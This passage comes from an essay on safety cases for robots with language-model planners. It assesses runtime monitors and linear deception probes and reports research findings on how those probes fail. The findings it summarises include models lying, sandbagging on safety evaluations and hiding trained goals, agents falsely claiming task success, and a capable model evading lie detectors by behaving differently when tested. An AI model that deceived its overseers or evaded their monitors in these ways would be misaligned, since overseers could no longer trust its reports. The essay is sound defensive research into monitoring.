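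These results support only the claim that, in this simulator and under ideal conditions, SMIRK rarely mistakes four kinds of plain solid that it never trained on for a person, and still recognizes most people. The results don't show that the detector would reject a deer or a road sign. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated scenes contain only what their scripts put there, so the examples of things that aren't people vary very little. They also gave every solid the same simplified radar signature. They expect the parts of the safety argument about data and deployment to change the most for a real vehicle.

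### Trusted monitors and safe fallbacks

Safety engineers prefer to rely on something simpler than a neural network. In the usual architecture, a complex component performs the task, a much simpler monitor checks it, and a safe fallback takes over when the monitor raises an alarm. Nuclear power stations and aircraft have such systems. The safety argument rests mainly on the monitor and the fallback, which engineers can analyse completely, so it needs few assumptions about the complex component.

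Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote a template for such arguments for Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory. It divides the top claim into claims about the learned sensor, the guards that detect when the system is leaving its safe region, and the recovery action that brings it back. Most of the difficult reasoning belongs in a further claim, which has to justify why those parts together make the system safe.

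The template has three kinds of guard. An environment guard checks the conditions, such as whether there is enough light for a drone's camera. A behaviour guard checks inputs and outputs against fixed limits. A health guard checks the learned component itself for signs of trouble. The template's examples include monitoring the component's activation patterns, so a probe would be a health guard. Another health guard, which needs no access to activations, repeatedly alters the parts of the input that mattered most to an answer and counts how often the answer stays the same. If a camera image of a hob still gives "off" in 95 of 100 altered versions, the confidence is 0.95. This confidence measures how stable the answer is, so a wrong answer can also score highly.

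Bloomfield and colleagues keep machine learning out of the guards in their worked example because the guards must be more trustworthy than the sensor. SMIRK uses a learned monitor to check a learned recognizer, and its fallback is the human driver.

The most rigorous kind of monitor uses runtime verification. Engineers write a required property in a formal language, and software checks it against the execution trace, a record of what the system does as it runs. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) presents this as a complement to proving everything in advance, which is impractical when part of the system is an opaque neural network.

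A "virtual cage", one of the examples that Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give of a guard for robots, shows how it works. Suppose a mobile robot must never go more than 2 metres from its base. With x as its distance in metres, the property is

G(x ≤ 2), where G means "at every moment".

A monitor that checks only this will react too late, because a moving robot needs room to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot moves directly away from its base at speed v and it brakes at 2.5 m/s², a better property is

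G(x + 0.1v + v²/5 ≤ 2).

The second term is the distance covered before the next check, and the third is the braking distance. At 1 m/s, a trace with x = 1.6, 1.7 and 1.8 gives sums of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1. The third sum breaks the rule, so the monitor applies the brakes and the robot stops at 2 metres. The calculation depends on a reliable position sensor, working brakes and basic physics, and it holds regardless of the language model's plan.

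The corresponding property for the hob is that the power is zero whenever the robot reports "off". With a power meter, that is just as easy to check. Without one, the monitor would need a camera and a network to interpret the picture, and someone would have to argue that the network is right. Bloomfield and Rushby call the kind of system with the meter "assuredly guarded" and the kind with the camera and network "unassuredly guarded". A system that relied on a probe on the planner would be unassuredly guarded.

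### Six questions for any monitor

SMIRK's results, and the defeaters that Bloomfield and colleagues collected for their template, suggest six questions for anyone who wants to use a monitor in a safety case:

1. Does it address a hazard that the safety case states?
2. Does it measure what the safety case claims?
3. Does it work across the operating domain?
4. Does it fail independently of the component it watches?
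5. Does its alarm trigger a safe response in time?
6. Does it stay valid after changes?

SMIRK's detector addresses only ghost braking. It runs only after the recognizer has found a pedestrian, so it can't find one the recognizer missed, and it can cause more misses by rejecting correct detections. An honesty monitor may have a similar side effect. If it wrongly flags a true report of a gas leak and the robot then withholds the report, the monitor has created a new danger. A safety case therefore has to cover both the hazard a monitor reduces and any it increases.

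The construction worker shows why the second question is separate from the first. SMIRK has to determine whether the object is a person, but the detector measures whether it looks unfamiliar. The two mostly agreed on the test images, but not for him. For the hob, the claim is that a burner is off, but an honesty monitor measures whether the planner's words match its internal state. They can match when the burner is on, or fail to match when it is off.

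The answer to the third question is partly no for SMIRK, because the detector is inactive in the last 10 metres, where there is least time to correct a mistake. Borg and colleagues did document this limit in their record of erroneous behaviour. A robot maker would need to document a probe's limits in the same way, for example that it works while the planner reads typed instructions but not when most of the input is video.

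SMIRK processed every image within the 100 milliseconds available, with a median time of 22 milliseconds and a maximum of 52. Its response when the detector rejects an object is more doubtful. SMIRK leaves the driver in control, but it has no interface to tell the driver that it has just ignored something, and the driver has less than four seconds to notice. With the hob, an alarm that only stops the robot's report may not be safe either, because an owner who hears nothing may assume the job is done. A better response is to cut the gas, or to tell the owner before they leave that the robot could not confirm the hob is off.

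The sixth question would have become pressing if SMIRK had developed as planned. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021) describes a future version that would retrain its networks every night to suit the individual car. A retrained recognizer draws slightly different boxes, so the autoencoder's errors shift and 0.004 may no longer be the right threshold. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that confidence scores a network learns to produce also need a new threshold after each change to the model, which may be impractical. If a robot uses a language model, its maker may not control when the model changes. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside suppliers can update a model without notice, which undermines any safety case for a fixed configuration. Any probe on the model would then need refitting.

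### When the monitor shares the mistake

Independence is the hardest of the six to establish for a probe, since the probe reads the very network whose error it has to catch. The rate of false reports that get past it is

P(false report) × P(no alarm | false report),

where the second factor is the chance that the probe stays silent given that the report is false. It is tempting to fill in that factor from a laboratory test. Suppose a probe catches 90% of staged lies and wrongly flags 2% of honest statements, and that the robot makes one false report in 400 attempts. The safety case might then promise one unflagged false report in 4,000 attempts.

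Now suppose that 70% of the false reports happen because the planner has misread the scene, as when steam hides the burner. The probe treats these reports like any other honest statement and raises an alarm 2% of the time. In the other 30%, the activations do contain evidence of the lit burner and the probe catches 90%, as in the laboratory. Then

P(no alarm | false report) = 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.716,

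and one false report gets through in about 560 attempts, seven times the promised rate. The probe itself has performed exactly as it did in the laboratory. The error lies in applying its result for lies to mistakes of perception. A power meter that failed in 10% of cases because of flat batteries would keep the promise of one in 4,000, because steam doesn't drain batteries.

The figures are invented, and a different probe might do better. The planner's activations could register that the view is hazy even while it concludes that the burner is off. Engineers could train a probe to read the haze, and it would act as an environment guard. This would depend on the network encoding the right warning, though. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that a confidence score computed as part of a network's own prediction is diverse enough to serve as the only guard, and a probe is in much the same position.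 (The same concern applies to probes on the models that control a robot's movements.)

SMIRK's detector is more independent than a probe, because it is a separate network with its own weights. But it uses the same camera and the same few training figures as the recognizer, and it processes only the part of the image inside the box that the recognizer has drawn. A fault in any of these can cause errors in both networks.

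Similar problems arise when the guard is conventional software. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss designs for self-driving cars in which a carefully engineered guard checks every planned manoeuvre against the car's model of its surroundings. If the perception system fails to detect a pedestrian, the pedestrian will be missing from that model, and even a guard with no errors will approve driving into the person.

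Adding more monitors helps only to the extent that they fail independently. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that five independent sensors, each with 90% precision and recall, would reach 99.1% by majority vote. If an object is absent from the training data of all five, they may all miss it, and voting would not help. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that there is no feasible way to confirm that two systems fail independently, and that some situations are hard for any system. If two components each fail once in 10,000 demands, and do so independently, they would fail together once in 100 million. Testers would need about 300 million demands without a joint failure to confirm that rate with 95% confidence.

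They do accept that modest confidence in independence is achievable, and that tests can reveal its absence. Such tests are fairly easy to run on a probe. Engineers could fog the lens, put a large pan over the burner or bring in an unfamiliar hob, and then count how often the probe raises an alarm when the planner is wrong. If it almost never does, the maker has found a sustained defeater for any claim that the probe protects against failures of perception. If it catches a third of the errors, the maker can claim that detection rate for those conditions. Whether a third is enough depends on the failure rates that standards require of such a function.

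### Whether the evidence must come from inside the model

Engineers disagree about how much a safety case should depend on a model's internals. In *Intrinsic AI Assurance*, Jha argues that safety cases for agents in safety-critical roles, including agents with bodies, need "intrinsic evidence", because records of a model's origin and benchmark scores offer little insight into the computations behind a particular decision. One of Jha's methods logs which inputs and attention heads (internal parts of the model) drove an output. Another checks a model's written reasoning with logical solvers and improves verified accuracy by 9 to 14 percentage points over earlier techniques.

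The first method could help the hob's manufacturer. If a log showed that the word "off" depended almost entirely on the robot's own command to turn the knob and hardly at all on the picture of the burner, engineers would know that the planner was assuming the command had worked, and could change the design so that it has to use the picture. But if the planner used the picture and misinterpreted the steam, the report would be false even though the log correctly showed that it depended on the picture. The second method has a similar limitation. A solver can confirm that "the hob is off" follows from "the knob points to off" and "a knob pointing to off means no flame", but this doesn't establish that either premise is true. Neither method therefore gives a failure rate for reports about the world.

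Bloomfield and Rushby start from the opposite assumption, that nobody can yet understand a large network well enough to rely on it, so they want guards outside the model, with different designs and preferably different sensors. They mention progress in linking concepts to groups of artificial neurons, but judge it well short of what assurance needs. In a companion paper, *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), they go further and describe language models as having no explicit model of the world, though implicit ones may emerge from training. Without either kind of model, an honesty monitor would often have nothing to read. The experiments with edited images in the previous section count somewhat against this possibility, since probes could often recover the correct answer when the model's output was wrong.

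Their approach is clearly the strongest where a simple sensor can settle the matter, but simple guards can be crude. A cut-off that stops the gas whenever the kitchen is empty would prevent the fire, but it would also interrupt every stew left to simmer unattended. Bloomfield and Rushby recognize this problem in cars, where an emergency brake may activate for a cardboard box. They recommend adding a middle layer, as in nuclear power stations, where a limitation system acts early so that the emergency shutdown is rarely needed. The middle layer only has to support the claim that it reduces how often the last layer acts, which is much easier to support than a guarantee of safety. Their approach leaves room for a probe that sends the robot back for another look to fill this role, though they would give it little credit.

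Ferrando treats the language model as opaque and supervises only its output, with monitors that could filter forbidden words, enforce safety rules or predict that a rule is about to be broken. His reason is that a model's full reasoning state is inaccessible, apart from limited signals such as probabilities. That is true for a robot maker that rents a closed model over the internet, but one that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can access every activation, even if nobody knows how to interpret most of them.

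The sentence "the hob is off" is the same whether or not it is true, but a monitor can also check what the robot did before it spoke. A rule could let the robot report "off" only if it has taken a new camera image or meter reading since it last touched the knob. On the tasks where Bai and colleagues checked this, both agents made most of their false claims of success without looking again. A few lines of runtime verification would have delayed all of those claims. It is unknown how many would have become honest reports of failure, because an agent that looks again can still misjudge what it sees. The rule would also delay true reports.

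None of the three positions has much operational evidence behind it. Ferrando offers a research agenda without experiments, Jha's figures concern models' reasoning, not robots, and Bloomfield and Rushby argue from long experience with systems that contained no language models. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of monitoring and auditing for deployed AI and found many proposed designs and prototypes but fewer tests in realistic operation. Lee and colleagues include "mechanistic" evidence among the seven families of evidence that a safety case can draw on. A maker may therefore include a probe's results in a safety case, but including them doesn't show how strong they are as evidence.

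For the hob, I would rank the power meter first, the rule about looking again second and the probe third. A maker with the first two might reasonably leave out the probe.

The order changes for tasks without a usable sensor, such as wiping peanut residue off a chopping board. A camera can't see the residue, so the planner's activations can't contain information about it, and looking again wouldn't help. The execution trace can still show that the robot wiped the whole board twice with a clean cloth. The robot should then report that it wiped the board, which its maker can support with evidence, and not that the board is free of peanuts.

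## A deception probe trained on instructed lies

Much of the later research on honesty monitors starts from a probe that Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) described in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. Other researchers call it the Apollo probe, after the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, which developed it. Researchers seldom observe models lying on their own initiative, so the team told a model to pretend to be honest or dishonest and trained the probe to tell the two apart. The probe did very well on the team's tests. A safety case would also need evidence that the probe detects lies the model wasn't told to tell, and that evidence has been much harder to get.

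### How the probe works

The researchers used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta. They inserted simple statements of fact, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", into the model's side of a conversation. They used each statement twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after the instruction "Pretend you are a dishonest person making statements about the world" (quoted in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, 2026). The statement's words were the same both times, and the model chose none of them.

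The researchers also dropped the last five tokens (pieces of text) of each statement. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that this keeps the probe from relying on whether the statement is true, since a statement cut off at "The blue whale is the" could still turn out true or false. The two copies then differ only in how the instruction affects the activations.

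Each remaining token supplied one training example, which paired its activations at layer 22 of the model's 80 layers with the label "honest" or "dishonest". The trained probe scores every token of a response and averages the scores. The researchers ran it on harmless answers to ordinary requests and set the threshold at the score that only 1% of those answers exceeded.

Averaging makes the result depend on what else the robot says. If the five tokens of "The hob is off." score 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6, the average is 0.5. If the robot first describes its route through the kitchen in 15 tokens that score 0.1 each, the average drops to 0.2. A threshold of 0.4 would flag the short report but not the long one.

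The tests were very different from the training data. In one, the model plays a trading bot that receives an illegal tip, may trade on it, and has to tell its boss whether it had inside information. In another, it deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation. In a third, it plays characters who stand to gain from lying. According to Natarajan and colleagues, the probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on tests like the first two. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) gives the reported detection rate as at least 96% at a false alarm rate of 1%.

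Part of that detection rate came from an error. Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute could reproduce the rate only by copying a discrepancy in the published code. The code set the threshold so that 1% of *tokens* in harmless answers exceeded it, instead of 1% of *answers*. The difference can be large. Suppose 95 of 100 harmless answers have 200 tokens each, all scoring 0.1, and the other five have 10 tokens each, all scoring 0.6. The short answers contain only 50 of the 19,050 tokens, so a threshold just above 0.1 flags fewer than 1% of tokens but 5% of answers. When Cooney and colleagues corrected the calibration, the detection rate on the role-play test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

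Even 73.2% may be somewhat optimistic, because the role-play test probably helped to shape the probe it measured. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the probe in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They chose layer 22 because it did best on role-play data, and they describe this choice as consistent with the original procedure.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledged that small changes, such as reading a different layer, could alter the detection rate a lot. They also noted that the probe sometimes flagged completely honest responses and partly responded to scenarios that merely involved deception.

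### How many of the alarms would be true

Even if the probe worked as first reported, most of its alarms could be false. Suppose that one robot report in 1,000 is dishonest. Out of 100,000 reports, 100 are dishonest, and the probe catches 96 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 honest reports, which adds 999 false alarms. Only 96 of the 1,095 alarms, or 8.8%, are true. With r as the share of reports that are dishonest, d as the detection rate and f as the false alarm rate, the general formula is

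share of alarms that are true = dr / (dr + f(1 − r)).

At the corrected detection rate of 73.2%, 6.8% of alarms are true, and catching every lie would raise that share only to 9.1%. The false alarm rate matters much more. For half of the alarms to be true at the corrected detection rate, the probe would have to flag no more than about one honest report in 1,400.

A stricter threshold usually lowers the detection rate, sometimes sharply. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports on a probe for falsification by AI agents that use software tools. Its AUROC was 0.979, but its detection rate fell from 56.8% to 18.9% when the researchers cut the false alarm rate from 2% to 1%. Gemini produced the lies, and the probe read the activations of a smaller open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed a transcript of what Gemini had done. A robot maker that rents a closed model as its planner could monitor it in the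 same way, but the probe would have no access to anything the planner represented internally but didn't write down.

The agents that Bai and colleagues put in control of robot arms made false reports far more often than once in 1,000. About 26% of Claude Code's claims of success were false. If a probe caught 73.2% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the true claims, about 96% of its alarms would be true. That share would fall as the robot improved and made fewer false claims, so an owner who had learned to trust the probe's alarms on an early model would be wrong to trust them on a later one. The Apollo probe would probably catch far fewer than 73.2% of Claude Code's false claims, though, since many of them were probably mistakes and not lies.

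A manufacturer also cannot assume that the false alarm rate would be 1% in a kitchen, because the researchers set that rate using ordinary chat. Even at 1%, there would be 1,095 alarms in 100,000 reports, and more than nine in ten of them would be false. That would be hard to justify if each alarm cut off the gas.

### Lies that the probe misses

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) built *Liars' Bench* to test detectors on many kinds of lie. It contains 72,863 lies and honest answers in seven data sets, all written by the four open-weight models under test. According to a summary in *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026), probes trained, like the Apollo probe, on pairs of instructions were near chance on most of the seven data sets when the threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary answers.

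In the hardest data set, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, such as one about making a pathogen more dangerous, although other tests show it does know. A probe of this type on Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Al Zami and colleagues found that a probe trained the same way on the model's middle layer ranked these lies well but flagged none of them at the benchmark's threshold.

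As with the hob report, the words alone don't reveal these lies. Llama's answer was exactly "I do not know the answer." in 78 lies and 112 honest replies. Al Zami and colleagues gave models questions they could answer and questions nobody could answer, and inserted the same denial after each. The difference between the average activations gave them a direction that separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two models, narrowly on a third and not on the fourth. A robot maker could copy the design by showing the planner burners that are on and burners that are off, and adding "The hob is off" after each. The resulting detector might still miss many lies. With thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each data set, none of the six detectors that Al Zami and colleagues compared caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

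Natarajan and colleagues conclude that developers should stop looking for one probe that detects every kind of deception. They trained 2,000 probes on a small model, Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the factual statements, the tokens and the layer. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the statements. In Llama 3.3 70B, the choice of instructions explained 71.0%.

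They then tried different instruction pairs on ten data sets of deceptive and honest answers. The standard pair had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single replacement raised it to 0.721, and picking the best pair for each data set raised it to 0.797. Hindsight contributed to the larger gain, since they picked each pair after seeing how it scored. In a fairer test, they generated 16 data sets, each with a known type of deception such as evasion or forgery. The probe designed for a data set's type beat the standard one in 12 of the 16, but was among the best three in only eight.

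A robot maker is well placed to use a matched probe because it already knows that the lie it wants to detect is a report of success after a failure. It could contrast an instruction to admit failed tasks with an instruction to hide them. When Cooney and colleagues trained the Apollo probe on the more varied data from Natarajan and colleagues, its median balanced accuracy across 31 models fell from 0.84 to 0.81. This is evidence against using more varied training data to build a universal probe, but the experiment didn't test a probe matched to one known kind of lie.

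The large effect of the instructions could mean that the probes detect an intention to deceive, as Natarajan and colleagues believe, or that they detect whether a response fits its instructions. One of the paper's own examples suggests the second explanation. A model was told to play a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. When it truthfully answered a question about software faults in the 737 MAX, the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive.

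The results of von Klinski and colleagues strengthen this suspicion. They had Llama play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. The Apollo probe's AUROC was 0.862 when false answers were given under the character's instructions and true answers under neutral ones. When both were given under the character's instructions, it was 0.438, slightly worse than guessing. The second comparison is closer to a robot's situation, because a robot works under the same standing instructions whether its report is true or false. Von Klinski and colleagues also trained a probe on examples where the instructions demanded wrong answers. It scored 0.976 on the second comparison, so better training data can remove at least this weakness.

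### Whether the examples are really lies

All these scores depend on correct labels for which examples are deceptive and which are honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that reliable labels don't yet exist for the kind of deception that matters most, strategic deception. A system deceives strategically when it systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. Chughtai had also worked on the Apollo probe, so the criticism comes partly from inside that project.

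A false statement may be a reflex rather than a strategy. An opossum plays dead by instinct, while a poker player bluffs because of what the other player will think. Smith and colleagues suspect that a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is more like the opossum. To tell the two apart, engineers need to change the situation and see whether the behaviour changes too. For example, they could vary whether the owner can see the hob. If the robot falsely reports success only when the owner can't check, it may be acting strategically, but if it does so equally often either way, the false report is more likely a habit.

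Role-play is harder to rule out. An actor who says something false on stage isn't trying to fool anyone, and most tests of deception give the model a part to play. Smith and colleagues describe a test in which the model plays a secret service agent who must answer the President's questions about a possible breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a short piece of fiction, describing its posture and steady voice between the false answers. When they asked Gemini who was most likely to write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, which it seldom did for prompts from real users. The Apollo probe's training instruction begins with "Pretend", so the probe may have learned to recognize acting.

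Models that can tell a scenario is artificial may behave differently in it, so a detection rate measured on staged lies may hold only when the model suspects a test. Cooney and colleagues suggest that a capable model could make its lies easy to detect during evaluation and save subtler ones for deployment. They know of no study that has looked for this in lie detection.

The third difficulty is that a prompt meant to produce a lie may change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this effect. They conclude that the first prompt had changed Gemini's belief about its identity, so its answer would be wrong but honest. Engineers who try to stage false reports by telling a planner that the hob is off could make the same mistake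 and end up testing their honesty monitor on honest reports.

### Five ways around the problem

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds and find all of them useful but insufficient. One is to ignore intent and look for any statement that the model believes to be false, as Liars' Bench does. This makes examples much easier to collect, but somebody still has to establish what the model believes. Another is to take labels from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. A model that writes "I should hide this" is easy to label, but this method would label a deceptive answer as honest whenever the chain of thought didn't mention the deception.

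A third approach is to train a model to hold a belief and conceal it. Cooney and colleagues combined this with the second approach and made 13 such models. One of them treats its user as a woman. It uses feminine grammar when the user asks for a translation into French, but when asked whether it knows the user's gender, it says no, even though it writes in its chain of thought that it does. On these models, the Apollo probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.52, compared with 0.85 when the researchers prompted the corresponding ordinary models to lie. The AUROC was still 0.75, so some of the failure was due to the threshold. Further training of a model can degrade a probe's performance, even if engineers refit the probe afterwards.

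The fourth workaround is to study agents in realistic settings, where their actions may reveal their beliefs. Software agents that conceal failures unprompted are an obvious source of cases. The last workaround is to train on simple examples and hope that the detector generalizes. Smith and colleagues object that, without reliable examples of strategic deception, nobody can check whether this has worked, though they don't predict that it will fail.

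Probing for deception has worked better than the Apollo probe's record suggests. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained larger probes on 163,016 transcripts, most of them artificial. They labeled a statement as a knowing falsehood if it contradicted something already clear from the conversation, such as the result of a tool call. They then tested the probes on lies that no reader of the transcript could identify. Two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one of them had it. The best probe separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies at a false alarm rate of 3%. Cooney and colleagues had found that the Apollo probe performed close to chance on this kind of test.

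That is a large improvement, and it shows that probes can detect some trained lies. But if a robot lied in one of every 1,000 reports, only about 3% of alarms would be true at those rates. Researchers also deliberately trained the hidden goals into the models, so the result doesn't establish how well the probes would work on a goal that arose by accident.

### What a power meter can settle

With a robot, engineers can at least find out whether a report was false. For example, they can check a report about a hob with a power meter, which leaves much less room for argument. Lies about exam questions can be harder to identify. When Cooney and colleagues checked one data set in Liars' Bench, their automated reviewer disagreed with 34% of the labels on supposed lies, apparently in part because the underlying exam questions had wrong or ambiguous answers.

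But the meter can't establish what the planner believed. Hollinsworth and colleagues' rule helps if a tool returns the text "knob at position 4" and the planner then reports that the hob is off. The rule is less convincing if the only evidence that the hob is on is a flame in one corner of a camera image, since the planner may not have detected it.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) addresses a similar problem by first asking an agent neutral questions, then counting its later false claims as deception only if it knew the relevant facts. The hob's maker could show the planner the same images in a fresh conversation and ask whether the burner is on. But as Smith and colleagues found with Gemini and Qwen, a belief in one context may not carry over to another, and the end of a long task is a very different context from a fresh conversation.

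Smith and colleagues find evidence of deception most convincing when someone's actions contradict what they have said. Unlike a chatbot in conversation, a robot can also provide this kind of evidence. After the robot reports that the burner is off, engineers could ask it to put a plastic bowl on the nearest clear surface, which is that burner. If it repeatedly carries the bowl past the lit burner to the table, but uses the burner when it really is off, it can probably tell whether the burner is on. Its false reports would then be much better test cases for an honesty monitor than instructed lies. If it puts the bowl on the lit burner, it was more likely mistaken about the burner, although poor judgement about plastic could lead to the same action.

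For the safety case, the maker may not need to settle what the robot believed. It could take all the false reports the meter found, whatever their cause, and count how many the probe flags. The claim would then be about false reports rather than honesty.

Cooney and colleagues similarly distinguish a weaker hope for lie detectors from a stronger one. They think it remains plausible that a detector could be useful as one auditing tool among several. The stronger hope is that it could support claims such as "there is less than a 5% probability that this model believes it has a certain goal". They sketched a structured argument for a claim of that kind, in which the detector's miss rate is only one piece of evidence. Anyone making the argument would also have to show that the test lies were at least as hard to detect as those in deployment, and that the model didn't behave differently because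 it recognized the test. They don't expect that anyone can currently do this with high confidence. A maker that wrote "the planner never knowingly misreports the state of the hob" into its safety case would have to make much the same argument. It could use its own records to support the claim "We investigated every trial report that the probe flagged".

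## An experiment on what a truth probe measures

With a power meter on every test hob, engineers could train a truth probe without asking the planner to lie. They would label the planner's activations by whether the burner was really off, fit the probe to those labels, and raise an alarm whenever the planner reports "off" while the probe reads "on". Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, found that such a probe can fail badly if all its training examples are honest. In honest examples, the truth is also the answer the model is supposed to give, so they can't show which of the two the probe has learned to read. In the main experiment, a truth probe fitted to honest answers ranked deceptive cases almost perfectly backwards, although another probe could still read the truth from the same activations.

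### The game and the two probes

The model plays a game about a secret bit, which is 0 or 1. The prompt states the bit, for instance by setting an access flag to 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for its value. Under the rules, the model should give an ally the true value and a rival the opposite one. It answers with one letter, using a code that changes from trial to trial, so K may mean 1 in one trial and 0 in the next. A probe therefore can't find the bit by reading which letter the model is about to write.

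Each trial has a true bit and a prescribed answer, the value the rules require the model to give. If the bit is 1, the prescribed answer is 1 for an ally and 0 for a rival.

Jayabahu trained some models on the game with rewards and told other models to deceive rivals. The main result comes from Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google. It earned 1 point for telling an ally the truth and 1.5 for deceiving a rival, and lost points for deceiving an ally or telling a rival the truth. After training, it deceived rivals on every trial and told allies the truth on at least 99.8% of trials.

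Jayabahu then fitted two linear probes to the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model answered, using the true bit as the label. The ally-fitted probe was trained on about 350 ally trials, and the mixed-fitted probe on 700 trials with allies and rivals. Jayabahu then tested how well each probe ranked about 150 new rival trials by the true bit.

### Why the two scores sum to one

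On ally trials, the prescribed answer is the truth, so the labels for truth and for the prescribed answer are identical in every training example. Fitting a probe to either label therefore gives the same weights, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. Testing the probe on more ally trials can't show which of the two it measures, because the labels are identical there too.

On rival trials, the labels are opposites. Here are four such trials with invented scores, where a higher score means that the probe leans towards 1:

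| Rival trial | True bit | Prescribed answer | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

The AUROC for the true bit compares each of A and B, where the bit is 1, with each of C and D, where it is 0. The trial with a bit of 1 scores higher in only one of these four pairs (B against C), so the AUROC is 0.25. The AUROC for the prescribed answer uses the same pairs, but here C and D should score higher. They do in three of the four, so the AUROC is 0.75.

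The two numbers always sum to one, because whenever a pair counts against one label it counts for the other, and a tie counts half for each:

AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1 − AUROC(true bit).

This follows from the labels alone, so it holds for any model or probe. A truth probe with an AUROC of 0.006 is also a prescribed-answer probe with an AUROC of 0.994. A score near 0 requires activations that still carry information closely related to the bit. Erasing the truth would push the AUROC towards 0.5, so the 0.006 should not be read as a sign that the model had erased or hidden it.

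### Results on the rival trials

At Gemma's final layer, the ally-fitted probe had an average AUROC of 0.006 over three training runs. The mixed-fitted probe scored 1.000 in all three, so the true bit could still be read from that layer. The same contrast appeared in several other models, but not all.

| Model, from Jayabahu | Rivals deceived | Ally-fitted probe | Mixed-fitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
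| Gemma 9B, trained with rewards | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama 8B, trained with rewards | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 14B, instructed | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama 8B, trained with smaller steps | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |

The last model told every rival that the bit was 1. This was false about half the time, which makes the model look like an inconsistent deceiver. The probe fitted to its ally data mostly followed the truth. Perfect aliasing therefore means that the training data can't rule out a probe that reads the prescribed answer, not that the probe will read it.

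A robot's false report rate can mislead in the same way. A planner that always reports "off" is wrong only when the robot fails, so its false report rate reflects the robot's physical skill more than the planner's reporting. Claude Code came close to always reporting "off" with the robot arms.

Reversing the ally-fitted probe would not fix it. If the probe reads the prescribed answer, the reversed version is right about rivals and wrong about allies, so engineers would have to know in advance which cases were deceptive. Reading an earlier layer would have helped with Gemma, where the ally-fitted probe worked in the middle of the network and began to fail around layers 24 to 26 of 42. But engineers with only honest examples would have had no test for finding the layer where it began to fail.

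### Two probes that passed the same check

Another of Jayabahu's experiments suggests that if a robot maker refits its probe after an update to the planner, checking the new probe on honest reports isn't enough. Llama 3.1 8B received 15 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals, while its weights stayed the same. Jayabahu fitted one probe to ally trials under a reference wording, froze it, and scored it under the other 14. For comparison, Jayabahu also fitted a new probe for each of those 14 wordings.

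On rival trials, the refitted probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, and the frozen probe's from 0.875 to 1.000. Under one wording, both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the rival trials with that wording, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986. Someone with only the refitted scores might think this wording had made the model hide the truth, but most of the difference came from how the probe was fitted.

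Keeping the old probe isn't always safer. Jayabahu applied a mixed-fitted probe from the original game, unchanged, to a version in which the model had to work out the bit. Its AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while a refitted probe reached 1.000. After an update, the maker should therefore run both the old and new probes on cases where the truth and the expected answer differ.

### How far the game resembles a robot

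The mixed-fitted probe had about twice as many training examples as the ally-fitted one, including labeled examples of deception. Jayabahu didn't compare probes trained on equal amounts of data, so although the result shows that the truth was still readable, it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.

The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may be reading a stored copy of it. A planner isn't told that the burner is lit and has to work it out from images. The closest version of the experiment gives the model the lengths of two queues and a rule such as "the bit is 1 if P is shorter than Q". On Gemma, the mixed-fitted probe was at chance up to layer 16 but reached 1.000 by layer 24, which is evidence against simple copying. However, that model was instructed, not trained, to deceive, and it did so on only 54.5% of rival trials. It also answered allies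 correctly only 73.3% of the time. Three attempts to train models on this version with rewards failed, so the contrast between 0.006 and 1.000 is established only when the prompt states the bit.

These results come from one game with single-letter answers, whereas a robot writes whole sentences at the end of a long task. A probe can also detect information that the model doesn't use. Steering Gemma along the mixed-fitted probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful.

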